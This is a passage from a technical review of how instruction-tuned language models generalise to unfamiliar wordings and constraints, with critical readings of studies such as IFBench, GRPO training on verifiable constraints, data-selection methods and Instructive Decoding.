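| Alpaca 7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 |

The average drop is 3.8 points, less than the "over five points" in the text of the paper. New wording seems to lower scores only slightly on most tasks but a lot on a few. On Vitamin C, a fact-checking dataset, Alpaca 7B fell from 51.4 to 18.1, which accounts for 4.2 points of its 5.6-point average drop. On Winowhy, which is about the reasons for reading a pronoun a particular way, T0++ fell from 99.6 to 60.9, which accounts for 2.4 points of its 2.8-point average drop. On MMLU, four of the five models changed by less than a point.

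The two sets of instructions may differ in more than familiarity. The familiar ones could fit any task of a given type, whereas the students wrote most of the new ones for one specific task. The drop did tend to be larger where the new instructions were farther from familiar ones in the model's internal activations, but the relation was weak (p = 0.08).

In a follow-up on seven BIG-bench datasets, Flan-T5 11B scored 57.4 with familiar instructions for the wrong task and 56.8 with correct instructions written by the students. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the model relies too much on having seen an instruction before. But the difference of 0.6 is well within the spread of about 2 points, and the wrong instructions called for the same answer format as the correct ones. The model's score also fell to 30.0 when the instruction told it not to do the task, which shows that it responded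 to the instruction's meaning.

Sun and colleagues report that a worked example in the prompt makes models slightly less sensitive to wording, but their scores for individual datasets don't clearly support this. On the datasets they tested both ways, new wording lowered Flan-T5 11B's scores by an average of 2.1 points without an example and 2.4 points with one.

If models do worse on new wordings because they have overfitted to the old ones, garbling the training instructions should help. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tested this in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* by tuning Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 123,000 examples. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in some or all of the instructions, and left the inputs and responses intact.

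Training on garbled instructions helped only slightly on garbled tests. Garbling every MMLU instruction lowered the score of Llama 70B trained on clean instructions by 6.7 points, from 78.1 to 71.4. The version trained only on garbled instructions lost 5.8 points, from 78.6 to 72.8. For the other three models, training on garbled instructions added at most half a point on garbled MMLU. The largest gain was on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where Qwen 7B scored 50.6 on garbled instructions after clean training and 53.8 after garbled training. The untuned model scored 54.9 on the same test, so garbled training mostly avoided the loss caused by clean training.

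This is evidence, though not decisive, that overfitting to wording doesn't play a large role. Deleting a word can remove information that training can't recover, and these test prompts included worked examples, which can reveal the task even when the instruction doesn't. Alajrami and colleagues also tuned Llama 8B on instructions with all their words in random order. It scored 62.3 on clean BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 60.9 after tuning on the original instructions. As in Kung and Peng's experiments, the rest of the training example apparently conveyed the task well enough.

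### Too few kinds of training task

Wang, Mishra and colleagues trained Tk-Instruct on random selections of up to 757 tasks. Rouge-L on new tasks grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks N:

score ≈ a + b · log₂ N

Each doubling of the number of tasks therefore adds about the same number of points, b, so going from 350 tasks to 700 helps about as much as going from 50 to 100. Adding more examples per task stopped helping at 64. A 770-million-parameter model trained on all 757 tasks scored about the same (48.0) as a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks (48.4).

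Training on more Super-NaturalInstructions tasks may teach a model more skills, but it also shows the model more wordings and answer formats, because each task has its own definition. The curve alone can't show which of these matters.

It also matters which tasks the model trains on. Kung, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Active Instruction Tuning*, selected tasks by how sensitive a partly trained model was to their wording. For each task, they took the model's answer y to an input x under the original instruction I₀, then dropped about a fifth of the words at random to make altered instructions I₁, …, I_k. The sensitivity is the average change in the probability of y:

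U = (1/k) Σⱼ | p(y | x, I₀) − p(y | x, Iⱼ) |

They averaged this over ten inputs per task, with k = 20. If an answer has probability 0.8 under the full instruction and 0.5 and 0.7 under two altered ones, U is 0.2.

With up to 340 training tasks, choosing the most sensitive tasks led to higher overall scores on new tasks than choosing at random. Tasks did not help if they had low sensitivity and the model also gave its own answers a low probability. This may be because additional tasks partly teach the model how to read instructions. If so, the explanations based on the number of tasks and the variety of wording overlap.

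Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested the role of subject matter more directly by training LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. One training set was broad, consisting of ShareGPT conversations and other ChatGPT replies from the web. The other was targeted at Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. For this set, ChatGPT wrote 6,000 questions and answers in the style of ten examples from the test's validation data. The scores on Natural Questions were:

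| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The targeted data closed 64% of the 13B model's gap to ChatGPT, while the broad data widened it. Yet crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best broadly trained model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That model had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for untuned LLaMA.

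Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model's knowledge comes mainly from pretraining and that a modest amount of tuning only helps bring it out. Their result on Natural Questions is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The test is scored by exact match, and the targeted examples had answers of a few words, like the reference answers. Conversational training encourages longer replies, which exact match penalizes. Some of both the fall from 17 to 10 and the rise to 22 may therefore come from answer format. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect a mismatch between the conversational data and their tests. Scoring the same replies for factual correctness, regardless of length, would help show how much of the difference came from knowledge.

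### Abilities lost in tuning

If tuning makes a model less flexible, the tuned model could do worse than its base model on an unfamiliar test. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight pairs of open base and instruction-tuned models in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* Their unfamiliar test was MedCalc, about 1,000 clinical calculations such as risk scores and drug dosages. They also used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model had 20 attempts at each question, which counted as solved if any attempt was right.

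The table gives the percentage solved by the base model, then by the tuned model:

| Model | MedCalc, no examples | MedCalc, one example | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 42.7 / 30.4 | 52.1 / 57.0 | 86.5 / 84.8 | 83.3 / 85.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 61.9 / 39.3 | 44.8 / 43.7 | 86.5 / 72.0 | 93.3 / 90.1 |
| Llama3 3B | 62.1 / 28.9 | 46.4 / 34.6 | 56.7 / 61.9 | 73.9 / 81.3 |
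| Qwen3 8B | 52.1 / 56.8 | 72.4 / 67.8 | 97.7 / 67.9 | 93.0 / 96.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.1 / 60.2 | 79.1 / 76.2 | 97.7 / 67.0 | 96.2 / 97.4 |
| Llama3 70B | 51.7 / 44.9 | 61.6 / 42.5 | 90.8 / 58.2 | 95.4 / 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.0 / 65.8 | 79.0 / 74.8 | 96.6 / 69.9 | 97.1 / 95.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 76.2 / 70.1 | 89.4 / 74.8 | 98.9 / 67.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 |

Without worked examples, the base model outperformed its tuned version in six of the eight pairs on MedCalc and seven on GSM8K. Eight examples made the pairs about even on GSM8K, which supports Munjal and colleagues' conclusion that tuned models depend on worked examples to reach their full accuracy. But on MedCalc, the base model still led in seven pairs after one example, and its lead more than doubled for Llama3 70B and Kimi-K2.

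However, the base and tuned models' attempts weren't comparable. For a base model, Munjal and colleagues took 20 different first tokens and continued greedily from each, which forces variety. For a tuned model, they sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05. At that temperature, a token whose logit is 1 below the top has about two billionths of the top token's probability, so many of the 20 replies would be nearly identical. Under this scoring rule, a model with a 5% chance of being right on each of 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of solving the question, compared with 5% if all 20 attempts are the same.

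The MedCalc results by category fit this explanation. Every base model beat its tuned version on diagnostic scores, which are often small whole numbers that a model can hit by luck when its attempts vary. On laboratory calculations, the tuned versions of Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 led by 11 to 23 points when given no examples.

The tuned models also had to put their reasoning and answer in JSON, while the base models wrote freely and a small language model extracted their answers. The JSON requirement seems to have lowered the tuned models' GSM8K scores. Without examples, tuned Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 all scored between 67 and 70, even though Kimi-K2 has about 70 times as many parameters as Qwen3 14B. The much smaller Qwen3 0.6B scored 84.8. Trouble with the output format could explain this pattern more easily than a lack of mathematical ability.

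Some of the base models' scores may also be copying errors. In all seven MedCalc categories, the scores for Qwen3 8B without examples are identical to those for Qwen3 0.6B with one example. Munjal and colleagues leave testing both kinds of model with identical sampling to future work, and until someone does that, their results are weak evidence about lost flexibility.

Better evidence comes from tests that treat the original and tuned models alike. In one such comparison, Alajrami and colleagues tuned Llama 8B on Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written examples. The model's score fell from 65.8 to 62.5 on BIG-Bench Hard and from 55.8 to 50.0 on GSM8K. When they tuned the same model on Dolly together with two larger datasets, its GSM8K score rose by about two points. Tuning can therefore weaken existing abilities, but whether it does depends on the data.

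### Differences that the text doesn't show

Even a model that reads every instruction correctly can lack information that determines the right answer. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) explain in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* why this gap also causes the usual methods of predicting the drop in performance to fail.

The usual way to estimate a model's performance on new data uses labelled examples from the old data and unlabelled ones from the new. If medical questions make up 10% of the old data and 30% of the new, each medical question gets a weight of three in the model's average error. The estimate is fair only if the weights account for every relevant difference between the two datasets.

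In practice, they can only account for differences captured in a language model's numerical representation of the text. A relevant variable may be missing because it was never in the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, or because turning text into a limited set of numbers discards information. If the missing variable affects both how common an example is in the new data and how badly the model does on it, the estimate is biased.

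Lin and colleagues bound the size of this bias, which gives a worst case:

worst-case loss = adjusted loss + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

Here σ measures how poorly the captured features predict the model's loss on an example, and ν is larger when the weights are more uneven. C_Y and C_D measure how much the missing variables would improve predictions of the loss and the weights, respectively, and ρ measures how closely those two improvements are related. If the adjusted loss is 0.20, σ is 0.4, ν is 1.5 and ρ · C_Y · C_D is 0.1, the worst case is 0.26. If the missing variables are irrelevant to either the loss or the weights, the extra term is zero.

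Researchers can calculate σ and ν from the data, but they have to assume plausible values for the other three. In a test with GPT-4.1, Lin and colleagues used competition mathematics problems as the old data and altered versions of them as the new data. The usual adjustment was too optimistic for superficial alterations, and even more so for alterations that changed the logic of the problem.

The worst-case estimate can match the true score if the missing variables are assumed to be strong enough. The same adjustment would also compensate for other errors in the estimate, so the match doesn't prove that missing variables caused the shortfall.

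Lin and colleagues' argument also applies to transfer between instruction datasets, though they didn't test such transfer. For example, the prompts in Seegmiller and Preum's WildChat data don't indicate which OpenAI model answered them.

### Which causes a change at inference time can address

Inference-time methods are most likely to help when the model already assigns a reasonable probability to a good response, which researchers call coverage. The clearest example is answer format, where restricting T0's output to the permitted labels raised its exact match on classification tasks by 17 points without retraining. This method needs a known list of labels, so it doesn't work for summaries or essays.

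A user can also correct for unfamiliar wording by rephrasing the instruction. In Sun and colleagues' tests, unfamiliar wording lowered scores by only 2 to 6 points on average, which limits the average gain from rephrasing, though a few tasks could gain much more. Sun and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and trained a prefix, placed before the instruction, to make the model's predictions similar across paraphrases. The prefix raised Alpaca 7B's score from 42.9 to 46.6 on new wordings of BIG-bench tasks.

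If tuning has made a good answer less likely without removing it, more varied sampling may bring it back, but someone then has to pick it out from the other samples. A score that counts a question as solved when any of 20 attempts is right doesn't measure that selection, so it overstates how often a single final answer would be right.

Changing how a model selects tokens can't supply a fact the model never learned. The model needs further training or a source in the prompt for that. Decoding methods also can't meet a requirement the prompt leaves out, such as the length of a summary, except by chance.

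## Unseen constraints, and what broader training achieves

Inference-time methods should be compared with better training, which requires knowing how much performance training alone can recover. Constraints on the form of an answer suit this comparison because programs can check them and researchers can write new ones that no model has been trained on.

### A test with 58 new constraints

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) tested whether models with such scores could also follow constraints outside IFEval's 25 templates. It introduced 58 new constraints, some based on what users had tried with chatbots. One requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, another requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and another requires words whose lengths are all prime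 numbers.

The test, IFBench, combines most of these constraints with user requests that WildChat's developers had kept out of its public release, so neither the requests nor the constraints should have been in a model's training data. A few constraints come with their own task, such as counting from 10 to 50 but printing only multiples of 7. People checked that each request and constraint made sense together. The final test has 300 prompts.

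Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. But they deliberately included difficult constraints in their test, and a harder test can by itself lower scores from above 80% to below 50%. For example, writing only in words of prime length is harder than avoiding commas, regardless of what a model was trained on.

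A reference model trained on the 58 constraints and tested on new requests would show whether overfitting or difficulty explains most of the fall. A score of 90% would point to overfitting, and a score of 55% to difficulty. Pyatkin and colleagues didn't train such a model, but they ran several training experiments that bear on the question.

### Training against a checking program

For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraints, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which programs score the model's own responses. It works as follows:

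1. Take a request from an instruction dataset and add between one and six constraints, leaving out combinations that contradict each other.
2. Have the model write 16 responses, sampled at a temperature of 1.
3. Run the checking program for each constraint on each response and add up the results to get a reward.
4. Compare each reward with the average for the same prompt, then make the tokens of above-average responses more probable and those of below-average responses less probable.

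A typical run repeated this for 2,000 steps, which took about a day on eight graphics processors. The reward for a response to a prompt with n constraints is

R = Σᵢ vᵢ · mᵢ · wᵢ  (i = 1, …, n)

where vᵢ is the checking program's result for constraint i, and the multiplier mᵢ and weight wᵢ determine how much that constraint counts. If v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and all the multipliers and weights are 1, R is the number of constraints met.

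The algorithm for the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In its usual form, it gives response j the advantage

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Suppose four responses to a prompt with three constraints meet 3, 2, 2 and 1 of them. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training reinforces the first response, discourages the last and does neither to the other two.

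If all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The method therefore needs a model that already meets the constraint some of the time. Having several constraints in a prompt helps, because responses that don't meet all of them can still earn different rewards.

### Gains on constraints outside the training set

The main experiment started from Tülu 3 8B, an open model, at the stage after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, making the better one more probable relative to the worse one. These scores come from the paper's table comparing models across benchmarks:

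| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The paper's introduction instead gives an increase on IFBench from 28.9 to 45.9. The 28.9 is the score of the finished Tülu 3 model, which had a further stage of training.

A gain of 19.1 points on IFBench is large for a model trained on other constraints. The gap between its IFEval and IFBench scores shrank by only 8 points, from 55.6 to 47.6, because its IFEval score also rose.

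However, some of the IFBench constraints repeat or closely resemble constraints in IFTrain. One IFTrain constraint requires a palindrome, and one in IFBench requires ten. IFTrain limits how often any lowercase word may appear, and IFBench limits how often any word may appear. Both include a constraint that puts a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. These three IFBench constraints belong to its "words" category, where the score rose most, from 7.0 to 48.1. In the "count" category, the score rose only from 45.3 to 53.1.

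Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models on IFTrain plus 5 to 25 of IFEval's templates. Including all 25 gave the best IFEval score but made little difference to the IFBench score. Training on a test's constraints raises the score on that test but does little for other constraints, as the overfitting explanation predicts.

Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than stopping at three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. This may be because longer lists of constraints produce fewer ties between rewards.

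Another experiment varied the numbers inside the constraints. For "at most N sentences", for example, one model trained on values of N from 20 to 40, while the test used values from 1 to 20. A second trained on the test's range, and a third on a wider range that included it. The first model consistently scored lowest on IFEval, while the third did about as well as the second and often better. All three were scored on the same test, so its difficulty can't explain the difference.

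Even here, overfitting may not be the only cause. An ordinary reply of ten sentences already satisfies a limit of 30, so all 16 responses would often earn the same reward. For limits like this one, the first model may have done badly because its training was too easy for it to learn anything.

Removing a whole category of constraints from training lowered IFEval scores most when the category was length or keywords, and barely changed them when it was letter case or format. But the starting model already met 94% of the format constraints and 83% of the letter-case ones, so it had less to learn from them. The small changes are therefore weak evidence that skills transfer between categories.

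Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with further DPO, starting from the same Tülu model and using the same prompts. For DPO, the checking programs picked out good and bad responses written by five other models. GRPO did much better than DPO on the practised constraints in IFEval (89.7 against 79.7) but only slightly better on the new ones in IFBench (30.6 against 29.3). Both IFBench scores are far below the 44.6 of the main experiment, so the choice of training prompts may matter more for unseen constraints than the choice of algorithm.

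In one version of IFBench, the conversation already contains an answer to the request, and the user then asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after reinforcement learning on ordinary prompts, scored 71.7 on this version and 45.9 on the usual one. The model could evidently meet many of these constraints when it had a draft to work from. Doing the task and meeting the constraint at the same time seems to be a separate difficulty. However, a rewrite that met the constraint but ruined the draft would still pass. Training on both kinds of prompt raised the model's score on the usual version to 54.8.

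### The cost to ordinary answers

The training that produced the Tülu model's gains also made it worse at open-ended requests, lowering its AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.2 points. Pyatkin and colleagues reproduce one response that shows how this can happen. The prompt is a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, with added requirements for length, highlighting and keywords. The model repeats the keywords in bold many times and never mentions the shop's prices.

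They also had GPT-4.1 rate responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts with the constraints removed, and it rated the original model's responses higher. Some loss is unavoidable here, because a summary is worse when its words must start with successive letters of the alphabet. AlpacaEval's requests weren't written to impose such constraints, so the drop in the AlpacaEval score suggests that the training also made ordinary answers worse.

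To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that scores how well a response answers the prompt. Let V be the reward from the checking programs and S the reward model's score. The final reward is

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
F = V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is around the average score. With one constraint, a good answer that meets the constraint earns 2, and a string of keywords that meets it earns 0.5.

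After 1,100 steps, the model trained this way scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to its starting score. It scored 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe its instruction following as slightly lower, but it kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points gained on IFBench. The shorter training may explain part of that difference.

These two runs give a fair standard for judging inference-time methods on a model of this size. A method that adds five points on IFBench without making ordinary answers worse would match the more careful training run. If a method adds 15 points, researchers would need to measure how it affects answer quality.

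### Other training methods and the same test

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to check constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge all others, such as style. The reward averages two scores. The first is 1 only if the response meets every program-checked constraint, and the second is 1 only if QwQ-32B judges that it meets all the others.

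The training set contained about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. To get realistic constraints, the researchers mostly had a model list requirements that an existing response already met.

When applied to the Tülu 3 model before DPO, this training raised strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval from 68.4 to 84.5. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score also rose, from 7.9 to 22.0, although the finished Tülu 3 scored 39.9 in the same comparison. Because the starting model's score was already low, the rise doesn't show that Peng and colleagues avoided the loss of quality that Pyatkin and colleagues found. When Peng and colleagues trained a stronger starting model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

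Much of the improvement on IFEval may have come from making the model more likely to give good responses it could already produce. Peng and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt before training the model. The share of prompts with at least one fully correct response was over 20% higher than the share correct on a single try. Sampling several responses and using the same checking programs to pick a correct one could achieve some of that gain without training.

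The training data covered five types of constraint, but scores rose on most of IFEval's types, including several outside those five. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that the training generalises to unseen constraints. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* reports that, in a later test, their Tülu model scored 85.0 on 108 IFEval prompts but only 23.6 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues had measured the same starting model at 20.7 on IFBench before this training. If the two measurements are comparable, the training added about 16 points on IFEval, whose constraints are fairly simple, but only about 3 on IFBench.

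The 2026 paper proposes a training method, CRPL, that teaches a model to notice small changes in a constraint. A language model rewrites one constraint so that it accepts more responses, fewer responses, a partly different set or an entirely different set. For example, "at least 300 words" might become "at least 200 words", "at least 400 words", "between 200 and 350 words" or "fewer than 300 words". A 350-word response satisfies the original but violates the last rewrite, which gives a useful pair for DPO.

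After training on 12,000 such pairs derived from IFEval, two models scored as follows:

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.2 | 90.7 | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.6 | 88.0 | 22.5 | 36.4 |

The Qwen model gained far more than the Llama model on IFEval but far less on IFBench. Gains on familiar constraints are therefore a poor guide to gains on new ones, even with the same training method.

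The paper also tested the Qwen model on rewritten constraints. Training raised the share of constraints it met from 78.7% to 94.3% on the original instructions, and from an average of 70.6% to 80.2% on the rewritten ones, so the gap between the two grew from 8 points to 14.

Even these averages don't show whether a model is consistent across rewrites of the same instruction. At the prompt level, the trained model passed 90.7% of the original instructions and 62.5% to 68.8% of the rewrites in each of the four sets. If each original had one rewrite in each set, the model could pass an original and all its rewrites at most 62.5% of the time, and about 18% of the time if its failures were independent. A user who often adjusts a prompt would notice the drop from 90.7%.

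### Selecting fewer, better examples

Instead of adding data, developers can try to keep only the best of what they have. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, chose examples by how much each one helps a model with related tasks. They first measure the difficulty of a response y to an instruction x:

D(y | x) = PPL(y | x) / PPL(y)

PPL, or perplexity, is the exponential of the model's average loss per token. A low D means that the instruction makes the response much easier to predict. The influence of a candidate example a on a related example b is then the drop in difficulty when a precedes b in the prompt:

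influence = D(y_b | x_b) − D(y_b | a, x_b)

If D falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the influence is 0.2. Han and Huang averaged the influence over five related examples, giving more weight to less similar ones. They kept the top 10% of the data after skipping near-duplicates.

They tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on two datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM. In all four combinations, a judge model preferred the responses of the model trained on the selected tenth of the data, but the model trained on all the data scored higher on IFEval. For Llama on Alpaca-GPT4, the average of IFEval's four accuracy measures was 48.8 with the full data and 42.4 with their selection. Four other selection methods gave averages between 34.1 and 42.3.

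Han and Huang conclude that following instructions depends more on having enough data than on its quality. This fits Pyatkin and colleagues' finding that a wider variety of constraints helps. But each model made three passes through its data, so models trained on a tenth of the data also had about a tenth as many updates. The IFEval comparison also doesn't include a model trained on a randomly chosen tenth, so it can't show whether careful selection beats random selection for this skill. It shows that judge preferences can improve while constraint following gets worse, the reverse of what happened to the Tülu model.

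### IFBench scores in 2026

Models have improved greatly but very unevenly on IFBench since 2025. The May figures below come from Ai2 (2026), the institute where IFBench originated. The November figures come from *IFBench Benchmark*, a results page by the company Artificial Analysis, which ran the tests for both sets of figures.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | November | 83.3 |
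| Grok 4.20 | November | 82.9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | November | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | May | 54.3 to 58.6 |

In 2025, a model that scored above 80% on IFEval and below 50% on IFBench had a gap of at least 30 points between the two. Grok 4.3's gap would be less than 17 points even with a perfect IFEval score, so the gap for the best models has shrunk by roughly half or more. For the Claude models of early 2026, it had narrowed little. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.0% on IFEval, about 35 points above the best Claude IFBench score in the table.

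General ability doesn't explain the IFBench ranking. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Artificial Analysis's overall index of model ability, but about 20 points behind it on IFBench. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at the top of a new version of the index, but none of them is among the top three on IFBench.

In an interview with Ai2, Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis said that scores instead cluster by developer. He said this is because most developers concentrate on coding and tool use, and progress there rarely improves constraint following. This suggests that the high scores come largely from training aimed at constraint following.

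Such training also makes the scores harder to interpret. Pyatkin and colleagues published IFBench's constraints and checking programs in 2025, along with a training set that resembles them. Developers can now train on similar constraints, or on the same ones, as they did earlier with IFEval's. So a model's score of 83% in late 2026 doesn't show how well it would follow constraints as unfamiliar as IFBench's were in 2025. Measuring that would require new constraints.

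## Subtracting the scores of a distorted instruction

Contrastive decoding changes a model's choice of words without training it further. It computes two sets of scores for the next token, one from a better run and one from a worse run, and favours tokens that score relatively well in the better run. In Instructive Decoding, both runs use the same instruction-tuned model, but the worse run gets a distorted instruction.

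### Contrasting a large model with a small one

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, proposed the technique for continuing stories, news and Wikipedia articles. Large models tend to repeat themselves or wander off topic in long passages, and small models do so even more. Li and colleagues therefore scored each possible next token w by

score(w) = log p_large(w) − log p_small(w)

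A token gets a high score when only the large model assigns it a high probability. In one example, the large model gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1 and was more likely to repeat "Hawaii" or "Honolulu". Subtraction ranked "1961" above both.

But subtraction alone goes wrong in two ways. First, a token that is extremely unlikely in both models can still get a high score. In the same example, "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ in the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the small one, which gave it the highest score of all. Second, a correct token can get a low score when it is very likely in both models. After the fragment "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the correct ending of "unicorn" scored close to zero.

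Li and colleagues prevented both errors with a filter that keeps only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the large model's top choice. After "unic", only "orn" passes, so the subtraction has no effect. Human raters preferred the resulting text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from top-p sampling.

Li and colleagues also weakened the worse run by hiding part of the preceding text, and they point out that this lets one model produce both runs.

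### How Instructive Decoding works

Kim and colleagues hide or distort only the instruction. Let I be the real instruction, Ĩ the distorted one and x the input. The model then produces each token of the response as follows:

1. Run the model on I, x and the response so far, which gives the logits z.
2. Run the same model on Ĩ, x and the response so far, which gives the logits z̃.
3. Multiply z̃ by a constant ε, usually 0.3, and subtract the result from z.
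4. Choose the token with the highest remaining score: y_t = argmax(z_t − ε·z̃_t).
5. Add this token to both runs and repeat.

Because of the last step, both runs always continue the same response, even where the distorted run alone would have gone another way.

Kim and colleagues tried four kinds of distorted instruction:

| Name | What the second run gets in place of the instruction |
|---|---|
| Truncated and shuffled | The instruction with random words missing and the rest in random order |
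| Null | Nothing, so that only the input remains |
| Random words | A random dictionary word (usually just one) |
| Opposite | An order to respond with the opposite of what the user asks |

They explain the method by analogy with anchoring, the human tendency to rely too heavily on the first information received. In their account, a distorted instruction anchors the model to a poor answer, and the contrast with that answer makes the real instruction's requirements clearer.

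### When the subtraction changes an answer

Suppose the permitted answers are "True" and "False". Their logits are 2.0 and 1.6 under the real instruction, and 1.9 and 0.4 under the distorted one. Ordinary greedy decoding would answer "True". With ε = 0.3, the scores become

True: 2.0 − 0.3 × 1.9 = 1.43
False: 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.48

and the answer changes to "False". This is an improvement if the model tends to say "True" regardless of the instruction. Kim and colleagues did find that Tk-XL, the 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct model, often settled on a single label in binary tasks, and that the method made its answers more balanced.

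A question whose correct answer is "True" could produce the same four numbers. The distorted run still includes the input, so it may give "True" the higher score because the input supports it. Subtraction gives the same result in both cases, so here it would turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

In general, label A loses its lead over label B only if

ε · (z̃_A − z̃_B) > z_A − z_B

At ε = 0.3, the subtraction overturns answer A only if A's margin in the distorted run is more than 3.3 times its margin in the normal run. In the example, the margins are 1.5 and 0.4, a ratio of 3.75, so A is overturned. Confident answers are harder to overturn, which partly makes up for the lack of a filter like the one Li and colleagues used.

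Oddly, if the model followed the "opposite" instruction and scored B above A in the distorted run, the subtraction would only strengthen A. With two labels, the answer can change only when the distorted run favors the same label as the normal run, and by a larger margin.

Kim and colleagues counted how often the subtraction changed tokens in the output of OpenSNI-7B, a version of LLaMA tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions. The top choices under the real and opposite instructions differed for 60% of tokens on classification tasks and 23% on other tasks, but the subtraction changed only about 7% of tokens in both cases. These were mostly tokens where the normal run had low confidence.

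### Equivalence with guidance, and the problem with sampling

Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, has a formula that looks different:

(1 + α)z − αz̃ = (1 + α) · [z − (α / (1 + α)) · z̃]

The factor in front of the brackets is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect which token scores highest. For greedy decoding, guidance is therefore identical to Instructive Decoding with ε = α / (1 + α). An ε of 0.3 corresponds to an α of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43.

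The factor does matter for sampling, because multiplying all the logits by a constant has the same effect as changing the temperature. When Kim and colleagues sampled from Tk-XL at a temperature of 0.7, the null version of their method lowered Rouge-L from 43.17 to 41.61. They attribute the drop to the method raising the probability of less likely tokens.

Subtracting 0.3z̃ without rescaling leaves the scores 0.7 times as large as under guidance, so sampling from them at a temperature of 0.7 is the same as sampling from the guidance scores at a temperature of 1. The test therefore compared a sharpened distribution with an unsharpened one. A temperature of 0.49 would have made the comparison fairer, and the method might have done better.

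### Small average gains on held-out tasks

The main experiment used the 119 English test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, with 100 examples each, greedy decoding and no worked examples. All four models had learned from the dataset's training tasks. These are their Rouge-L scores:

| Model | Normal decoding | Null | Opposite | Gain with opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tk-Large (770 million parameters) | 41.10 | 41.79 | 42.21 | 1.11 |
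| Tk-XL (3 billion) | 45.36 | 46.35 | 46.69 | 1.33 |
| Tk-XXL (11 billion) | 46.01 | 47.29 | 47.43 | 1.42 |
| OpenSNI-7B | 48.05 | 49.04 | 49.47 | 1.42 |

The gains are consistent but small. Kim and colleagues also tested OpenSNI-7B with normal decoding, and it scored 46.20 with the prompt template from its own training and 47.85 with the one from Super-NaturalInstructions. That 1.65-point difference is slightly larger than the gain from the decoding method.

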